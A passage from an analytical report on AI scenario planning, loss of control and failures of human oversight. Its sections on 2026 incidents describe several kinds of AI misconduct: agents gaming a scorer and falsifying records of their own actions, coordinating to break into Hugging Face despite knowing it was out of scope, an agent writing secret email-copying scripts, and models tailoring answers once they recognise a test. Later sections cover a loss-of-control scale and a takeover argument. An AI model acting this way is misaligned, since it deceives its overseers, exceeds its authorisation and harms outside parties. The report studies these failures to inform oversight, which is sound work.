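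Members of the public who discussed the five scenarios prioritized safety over capability. The office held these discussions quickly and on a smaller scale than it wanted, so they are only a rough guide to public opinion.

### The health department's version

The 2026 report includes a case study by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to its own work. The department assumed AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the British health system would deploy and govern it. It kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry.

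The health version also reworded the uncertainties. According to the Government Office for Science, the Security uncertainty changed from whether AI will remain controllable to whether governance frameworks can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness".

The health department had good reasons for such a change. It can't align a model that an American company trains, but it can write procurement rules and approve medical devices. The department wanted to stress-test its own strategies, and a question about governance is closer to the decisions it makes.

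But the rewording shifts the question from machines to rules. Suppose that in 2030 a hospital uses an AI agent to decide which patients to see first. The agent has learned to favour patients who improve its performance figures, and it explains its choices in a way that hides this. An official working from the original question would ask whether the agent does what the hospital wants, and whether staff could stop it. If the official used the reworded question instead, they would ask whether the approval process handled the risk, and whether it delayed the purchase. An agent that hides its aims could pass the approval process, so the official might then see nothing wrong.

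Take-Off has the same difficulty in a larger form. Its leading system makes every incident look minor and every repair look successful, so governance appears from the records to be managing the risk well until very late in the story. The department kept the scenario but changed the scale in a way that makes the scenario's central danger harder to register.

Including competitiveness in the new axis causes a separate problem. A safeguard that keeps systems under control improves the score on the original axis even if it is expensive, but on the new axis it counts as a partial failure if it slows the industry down. Examples would be suspending a suspect system across every hospital, or refusing to buy a product until its developer can explain how it reaches decisions. The new axis counts the slowdown against these measures from the start, although a stress test is supposed to weigh it later,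 against the harm they prevent.

The department's decision to assume high capability also removed Open Frontier, the scenario in which operators lose control of cheap, openly available models with modest capabilities. Hospitals might want to run such models on their own computers to keep patient data private, so this omission may matter as much as the rewording.

The department didn't necessarily ignore loss of control. Anyone who read the Take-Off narrative in an interview could have raised it, and the department says it kept the underlying logic of the original scenarios. The case study describes the method but reports no findings, so it doesn't show whether the interviews returned to loss of control, which the axis no longer covered.

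### How far the comparison goes

The two reports have different readers. The World Economic Forum wrote for companies, which mostly buy AI systems and have little reason to pay for basic research on keeping them under control, so it is unsurprising that its nine strategies omit such research. They also omit oversight, which is harder to excuse because a company is responsible for deciding what an agent may do inside it.

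The Government Office for Science deliberately makes no policy recommendations, while the Forum makes nine. It says that government intervention could prevent serious and potentially existential harm, and that systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic advances in capability. But it leaves the choice of intervention to departments, and a department could read all five scenarios and still recommend only training courses.

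It also gives departments a quicker way to question a plan, which would work for the Forum's strategies too. Officials take a policy they expect to succeed and ask what happens if it fails. In one of the office's examples, safety checks agreed between government and AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses. A company could question its plans for AI agents the same way in an afternoon, without drawing a new grid.

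The choice of participants may explain some of the difference. The British project team included staff of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Most of the outside contributors on the Forum's list work for companies such as Siemens, Volkswagen and Repsol. Executives from manufacturing and energy firms know a great deal about hiring but presumably know very little about models that deceive their evaluators.

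### Other scenario exercises

A scenario report can bring the control of AI to policymakers' attention without making it a main variable. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that differ mainly in whether AI research accelerates itself and whether one actor or several dominate development. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, the slow-progress scenario, agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. One ending is a calm period of useful, modest AI. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from an openly available model, and criminals use the altered versions for waves of ransomware attacks, which is misuse by people rather than a loss of control.

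The think tank's recommendations are general. It names five areas where policymakers should strengthen resilience, including technical safeguards. It warns that current oversight methods, such as training models on human feedback, may fail as models become more capable, and that humanity then risks losing control of powerful systems. The Forum also noticed control problems in its scenarios but left them out of its main messages.

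The OECD's scenarios vary only the pace of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, from a stall to rapid acceleration, as a baseline for analysing AI's effects. According to a summary by NRAT, a Ukrainian repository of academic texts, the systems in the fastest future pursue broad strategic goals on their own and cooperate with people where necessary. A government using this baseline would have to ask for itself what happens when the systems don't cooperate. Leaving that question to others is reasonable for a study of capability, and the OECD says the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

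The OECD has dealt with control more directly elsewhere. Its *AI's potential futures* summarises an earlier report that lists ten risks and ten priorities for governments. One of the risks is that AI systems pursue objectives that don't match human intentions, with "possible catastrophic consequences". The priorities include funding for safety research, measures against competitive races that encourage companies to cut corners, and training for workers, so the report addresses misalignment without leaving out reskilling.

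These few documents can't show that including a risk causes the recommendation. Authors who already worry about misalignment will probably put it in their scenarios and ask for money to study it. A fairer test would give the same experts two versions of a scenario set, one with a failure of control and one without, and compare the policies they choose.

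## AI systems that act on their own

A risk analysis needs a list of who might cause the harm. For AI, the list usually consists of criminals, careless firms and hostile states. Analysts who treat AI purely as a tool have to trace every harm back to a person or organisation on that list. They attribute a fraud to the criminal behind it, and a wrong diagnosis to the company that sold the software or the hospital that misused it. If they also count the AI system as an actor, they have to ask what it is pursuing, what it can access, and who would notice if it went wrong.

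A system can be listed if it takes steps nobody chose, and if asking what it is pursuing predicts those steps better than asking what its owner wants. Putting it on the list doesn't require believing that it is conscious or excusing its owner. Words like "tried" here describe what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote out, whether or not it experiences anything.

### One break-in, classified twice

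On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an "autonomous AI agent" had broken into its systems. The company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also didn't know which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An analyst who treats AI as a tool would have recorded a crime, or perhaps espionage, by an unidentified person. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in during a test. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The analyst would then have to reclassify the event from "criminal" to "careless firm", because none of the analyst's other categories fits.

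"Careless firm" is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI designed the test, switched off some safeguards for it and failed to act on warnings. California sued the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an internal culture that puts growth above safety. But Bonta also calls the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". So a prosecutor can hold the firm responsible without treating its agents as mere tools.

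The label leaves out that nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. The two classifications lead an analyst to different answers:

| Question | AI only as a tool | AI also as an actor |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the break-in? | A firm that ran its test carelessly | That firm, and agents pursuing a passing score |
| What would make another one more likely? | More careless firms | Also more agents, more capable agents, and training that rewards cheating |
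| What would help? | Liability and better test set-ups | Also different training, monitoring of agents, and a way to stop all of them at once |
| When is the case closed? | When the firm has repaired its test | When somebody knows why the agents did it and whether they would do it elsewhere |

### What the agents did in July

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they mark, it took out nothing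 important to their conclusions.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness. The test designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but while looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

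The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer without doing the task. But their instructions stated that any approach other than doing the task would earn a fail, and they inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check. So hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. The threat of disqualification may deter a person from cheating, but it led these agents to research how to hide it.

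The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July about 700 agents were taking part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined quickly. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because it would help the others. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

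By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified. The break-in had also revealed little about the scorer, and activity fell sharply.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to trick the automated scorer, never to deceive people. This finding calls for some caution because the investigators couldn't read millions of words themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and worry that its summaries were too charitable to the agents.

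### From training to a late response

Several things have to go wrong in a row before a system does serious harm on its own. Training has to leave it with a goal or habit nobody intended, and testing has to miss this. Somebody has to give it access and time. The system then has to act outside its authorisation, and people have to be slow to notice or stop it.

On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine much of this chain. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will work inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models don't show it under tough testing, that they haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

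There is already good evidence of unwanted habits at the training step. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and cheating sometimes scores well, a problem known as reward hacking. The habits behind the July attack had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run was told to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open, and it tried to get around its restrictions. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents were swapping such notes while OpenAI was training the research model that later drove the attack. The model may have learned the habit then, but nobody has established this. The METR and Redwood investigators' remit did not include how training produced the behaviour, and The Decoder reports that METR wants separate investigations of root causes.

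*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a stranger case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November and which doesn't look like cheating. In a training run on 17 October, an agent was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, a summary replaced its working history, a routine step that keeps a model from running out of room. The summary was accurate, yet the agent began to look for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. In its reasoning, it called the recipient "attacker". It reread its instructions, noticed that they had nothing to do with email, and attributed the mismatch to a quirk of the test environment.

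The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case. The company found eight similar cases in the same training run. It suspects the cause was training data meant to protect models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. If so, a safety measure taught the model to act out the attack. OpenAI withdrew one such dataset but doesn't think it can be the only cause, since models trained without it behaved in similar ways.

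These cases show habits that developers did not want and do not fully understand. Training might also produce a lasting aim that a system carries from task to task and hides until it can act on it, but this is conjecture.

Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who says that systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 3 December, writing that fixed tests cover only risks it already knows about, and that models can recognise the tests and tailor their answers (РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, 2026). But one of OpenAI's studies found that the models that did this the most heeded warnings more often in real work than in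 comparable tests. The idea that a model might behave well in tests in order to misbehave later is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't describe what happened in July, when the agents misbehaved during the test itself.

Access and time are the easiest part of the chain to check, because people decide how much of each to grant. Some of the July agents had budgets that let them run for many days. Outside the laboratory, a firm that follows the World Economic Forum's advice to build its business around networks of agents would give those agents both access and time. How much access a system would need to cause a national emergency is unknown, but limiting access is easy. As Cornelißen points out, an agent that is writing a document doesn't need to send email, and without that permission a mistake has no consequences.

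Agents have also acted outside their authorisation elsewhere, though the evidence varies in quality. In June an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian article relaying the magazine *Science Focus*, reports this and says the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic investigation into whether the agent had affected other government systems. ITPro also mentions the hacking of an Australian government website. Both accounts are brief and secondhand, so the case carries less weight than the July attack.

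In another case the agents did little visible harm. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had kept this to itself and promised rules for disclosure. It published its first six reports under those rules on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and by late November it had published more than two dozen.

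Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all during evaluations in which its models mistakenly had internet access. According to the Hindustan Times, one model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model may have simply confused the two, which an analyst would call ordinary error. In another case, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off.

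The same newspaper cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents. The think tank recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Reports increase when more people use agents and when journalists pay more attention, so we can't conclude from the rise that each agent is becoming less reliable.

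The slow response is the best documented part of the July case, because OpenAI published its own timeline:

| Date (2026) | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down a shared service; staff find a serious compromise and take the service offline |
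| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and containment. In early July, the people in charge of incident response hadn't realized that agents were communicating with each other on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

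Safeguards against human misuse also hindered Hugging Face's investigators. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so Hugging Face had to reconstruct the events with a freely downloadable Chinese model on its own machines.

### Three degrees of loss of control

The events so far range from a spammed wiki to a break-in at a major company, and the worst scenarios in the literature end in human extinction. A planner who calls all of these "loss of control" will have trouble setting priorities. In November 2025 Apollo Research published *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a scale for loss of control.

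They began by comparing existing definitions of loss of control, which disagree about how severe it must be. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes cases where a system behaves contrary to its instructions. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, includes only cases where people have no clear path to regaining control. The agent that wrote the email scripts would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

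The Apollo team then gathered concrete scenarios from the literature and plotted 12 of them on a graph with two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Three groups emerged, with boundaries that the team describes as inexact:

| Degree | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold at which the US government treats an event as national | Relatively easy to contain |
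| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, for example human extinction | Permanent |

The July break-in was probably a Deviation by these criteria. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The email scripts never ran, so it's debatable whether they reach even that level. How to classify the Medicare case depends on what the Australian investigators find.

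Scenario writers can use the scale to describe a serious failure of control that doesn't end the world. Its weakness is that it ranks events by their outcome. Two agents may behave identically yet end up in different groups because one wandered into an unimportant server and the other into a hospital's. An analyst who only records July's events as a Deviation has measured the damage but learned little about what the same agents would have done with a more important target.

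Stix and colleagues also separate two triggers, misalignment and what they call "pure malfunction", a fault with no conflicting goal behind it. They argue that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because a capable system with broad permissions could still malfunction. The email agent is hard to assign to either. It carried out a coherent plan against the user's interests, but it doesn't seem to have gained anything, and it failed to deliver the document it was supposed to write.

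The team expects economic and strategic pressure to lead people to deploy more capable systems in more sensitive places, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control. They think it very likely that a threat would eventually appear after that. Their argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities. They also leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain.

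### Sceptics and their critics

A sceptic can accept every fact about what happened in July and still see it as the result of a badly run test. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products use, and it says those would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On this view, the agents acted like students who cheat under pressure, but with more skill and fewer inhibitions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were just completing a task and may not have regarded what they did as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution.

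The investigation in August weakened part of that account, since the agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was out of scope. But it also produced evidence for the sceptics. Some agents volunteered for experiments that crashed their own runs, which is odd if they wanted power or even their own survival. The agents also lost interest in Hugging Face, partly because they learned little there about the scorer, whereas agents seeking power would presumably have kept administrator access to a major AI platform.

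One reply is that the behaviour also appeared outside a test of hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and that others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The episode in May began with a spreadsheet. Score-seeking also doesn't explain the email scripts, since the agent had nothing obvious to gain from them.

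Bad configuration is not rare. OpenAI found a serious compromise on 5 July, made repairs and had the same problem again within three days. Few companies that deploy agents will have its expertise, although their agents may also be fewer and less capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her own behalf in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a "major warning shot" and might be the last one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees with the sceptics that the agents stole information to do well in an exam, but he draws the opposite conclusion. The Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that such events could easily happen in financial markets.

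### Christiano's comparison with a takeover

In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, given over three nights in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano made the most ambitious argument from the July events. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and later led AI safety work for the US government. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

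Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to the published summary of his lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would. The investigators reported that agents meant to be isolated found each other, divided up the work, got out of their test environment, took over machines belonging to others and practised falsifying their records. The agents also recruited newcomers, most of whom joined within a short time.

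According to the summary, two main escalations were missing. The agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The METR and Redwood findings support the first point, because the concealment was aimed at a piece of software.

How reassuring this is depends on how hard those two steps are. A scorer stands in for the people who wrote it, so an agent that will deceive the scorer to get a better mark might also deceive the staff if it worked out that they were about to end its run. It would need a better understanding of its situation, but no new goal. Wanting to take over seems a much bigger step, because the July agents' aims went no further than the test. Christiano argues that training produces models that want high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Someone who accepts this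 can imagine a system that secures its score by removing everyone who could lower it. Nobody has observed such a system, and the July investigators had no mandate to find out whether the agents would have done anything worse.

Paul Christiano's probabilities are high and easy to confuse. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for a takeover in 2027. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would expect roughly a 50% chance that a takeover happens at all. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI could be powerful enough within a year to overthrow the government. This estimate can be higher than his 10% for a takeover because it concerns what AI could do, not what it will do. Christiano says that no model or comparable set of past events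 supports such numbers, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. These estimates are evidence that a well-informed insider is alarmed, but they are not measurements.

In the lecture that Gibbs describes, he also suggests that people might not be able to switch such systems off, because an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took drastic action to shut the system down, citizens might not know whether the government was responding to a dangerous AI or abusing its power. This is conjecture too, but the Hugging Face case offers a small parallel. For five days in July, the victim knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI began containing its agents the same day it made the connection.

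## Failures of human oversight in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the services the rest of society depends on, such as power, water, transport, payments and health care. Operators increasingly use AI to forecast demand, rank alarms or adjust equipment under staff supervision. Oversight fails when the supervisor doesn't notice, understand or correct the system's errors in time. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the record of their actions, but oversight of a system that sets the pressure in a city's water pipes can fail just because the system makes an occasional error while its supervisor is busy.

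Foresight that assumes AI stays under control tends to miss this risk, because a control room usually has a named supervisor and an off switch, and so looks controllable on paper. Oversight works only if a person is watching, notices an error in what the system did or recommended, understands it and intervenes in time, and the company can then keep the water running without the system. If each of these five steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

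### Watching

Suppose a control room's AI takes 200 actions a shift, such as opening a valve or rescheduling a pump. One action in a hundred is wrong, and the staff catch 90% of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.) The number of errors that get past them is:

errors that pass = actions × share that are wrong × share that staff miss

That comes to one error every five shifts. The company is pleased and extends the system to 20,000 actions a shift, with the same staff. The AI is no less accurate, but the staff have far less time for each action and catch only half of the errors.

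| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per shift | 200 | 20,000 |
| Wrong actions (1%) | 2 | 200 |
| Share that staff catch | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that pass | 0.2 | 100 |

Five hundred times as many errors now pass, because there are 100 times as many actions and supervisors miss five times as large a share of the errors. It is generous to assume that they catch even half. One supervisor who checked every action in an eight-hour shift would have 144 seconds for each of 200 actions, but less than a second and a half for each of 20,000. To get back to 0.2 missed errors a shift without better checking, the company would need a system that was wrong once in 50,000 actions.

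Staff could instead check only the 200 actions that could do the most harm, while fixed limits keep the others within a range where mistakes do little damage. About 198 errors a shift would still pass unchecked, but they would be small. This works only if engineers can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, though the limits, at least, don't depend on anyone's attention.

The company could also use AI to do some of the watching. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 sensor readings a day, ten of which come from real faults. It detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy readings. Staff would get about 109 alarms a day, of which only nine would be real. Even a fairly accurate monitor can therefore teach people to ignore it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote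 with partners in six other countries, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. (Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, for example in a dam or a water treatment works.)

### Noticing

People overseeing a machine may still accept its recommendations and disregard evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, but many recent experiments are in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers one by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when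 the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the study shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a working product misleads them.

Training doesn't remove the problem. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions with deliberate clinical errors. Those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

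The best recent evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent to write six small pieces of software. Two of the six were correct, two had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, although the researchers had warned them that the check covered only basic functions. After 79% of their misses, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether the work was sound would probably have revealed few of the defects they missed.

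Practice helped somewhat. Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their results. More skilled programmers also did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. This suggests a company should choose supervisors who know the underlying work, even if they are new to the AI.

Seeing the agent fail also made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but the pattern matters for infrastructure because a good system produces long runs of correct actions, so its supervisors will nearly always be working some time after the last visible failure.

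Other studies found much weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all gave experts work that suited them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public, and finds that both groups switched to incorrect AI advice less than 10% of the time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' visits to specialists. The trial found no detectable change in the doctors' notes, but it did not test whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

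Control-room staff are experts doing their own jobs, so the survey gives some reason to expect less bias from them than from online workers. But they may supervise the same reliable system for years, which no laboratory session reproduces, and there is little evidence from control rooms themselves. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant in which one of four groups had AI support. Each group had 23 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The task is closer to running a power station than reading mammograms is, but a study of students can't show how a crew behaves after ten years without an incident.

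### Understanding

An operator who notices something odd has to decide whether the system or their own judgement is wrong. Suppose an AI recommends cutting power to a district because it predicts that a transformer will overheat, but the temperature gauge looks normal. The operator can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the AI has picked up a real pattern that no person would see or has learned from data that no longer fit the grid.

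Asking the system for its reasons doesn't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. The agencies behind the infrastructure guidance want operators to request explanations, but they say it is an open question whether the available tools are good enough for industrial equipment. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses.

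Such checks take time, however, and people avoid them when they are inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did annotation work with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. A company that promises both faster work and careful human review should say which takes priority when they conflict.

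### Intervening in time

How quickly people can intervene depends on the role the company has given them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person can approve 200 actions a shift but not 20,000. They may keep the same job title when they stop approving each action, so a scenario writer who reads only the organisation chart would miss the change.

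Regulators have begun to accept that human oversight has limits. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". CISA and its partners also urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

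Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank thinks widespread use of autonomous agents could speed up the movement of deposits and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent did what its owner wanted. A treasurer who learns on Monday morning about withdrawals that began on Saturday night may have full authority to act but be too late to do anything useful.

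Stopping a system can also create problems for the person who does it. An operator who halts a metro line because of a suspected fault has to explain the delay to thousands of passengers, whereas one who lets the trains run can usually say that the system reported no problem. Unless managers protect people who stop the system and turn out to be wrong, operators will probably use the off switch less often than the procedures suggest.

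### Running the service by hand

The hardest step comes after the switch, because people lose skills they don't use. In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". Automation leaves people to take over when the machine fails, but removes the daily practice that would prepare them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopy, the rate at which they detected growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, across 1,443 procedures. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, states that evidence on whether such tools improve or erode doctors' skills is still scarce.

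A second obstacle is the volume of work. Staff in the hypothetical control room once handled 200 actions a shift, and the system now takes 20,000, which no crew could do by hand, however well trained. If the city's water supply has come to depend on those fine adjustments, the realistic fallback is a cruder service, with fixed pressures and perhaps some dry taps on high ground. Engineers have to design that service in advance and find out which customers, such as hospitals, can't tolerate it.

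None of this means manual work is safer in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. A company with a good system may have fewer accidents in most years than it had before, but be less able to cope when the system goes wrong.

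### When ten operators use one model

So far the example has covered one company, whose neighbours could lend it staff or electricity. If ten operators each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given month, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten rely on one model and the failure comes from a fault in that model, the chance is 1%.

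| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one operator fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | About 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The average failure rate is the same whether operators fail independently or share a model, so an operator that looks only at its own record will see no difference. The shared model even produces fewer months with any failures. Real cases lie between the two, because operators train staff differently and connect the model to different equipment. But even if only one failure in ten came from a fault common to everyone, the chance that all ten operators would fail together in a month would be about 0.1%, still far higher than if failures were independent.

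Supervisors can also fail together. If ten control rooms get the same plausible but wrong recommendation, an operator who phones a colleague at another company for a second opinion will hear that the colleague's system recommends the same thing. This agreement would normally be reassuring, but here both recommendations come from the same source.

Finance has the clearest warnings about common suppliers. In a speech in May 2026, Liz Oakes of the Bank of England said an outage could disrupt payments and settlement or cause firms to miss margin calls (demands for cash to cover possible losses), which could lead customers to withdraw their money. She added that because firms depend on a few outside providers, one provider's trouble can spread to many firms. In November, Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank had cited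 recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one supplier of critical software. Those outages were failures of computing services rather than AI judgement, but errors in a shared AI model would spread in a similar way.

### What authorities ask of operators

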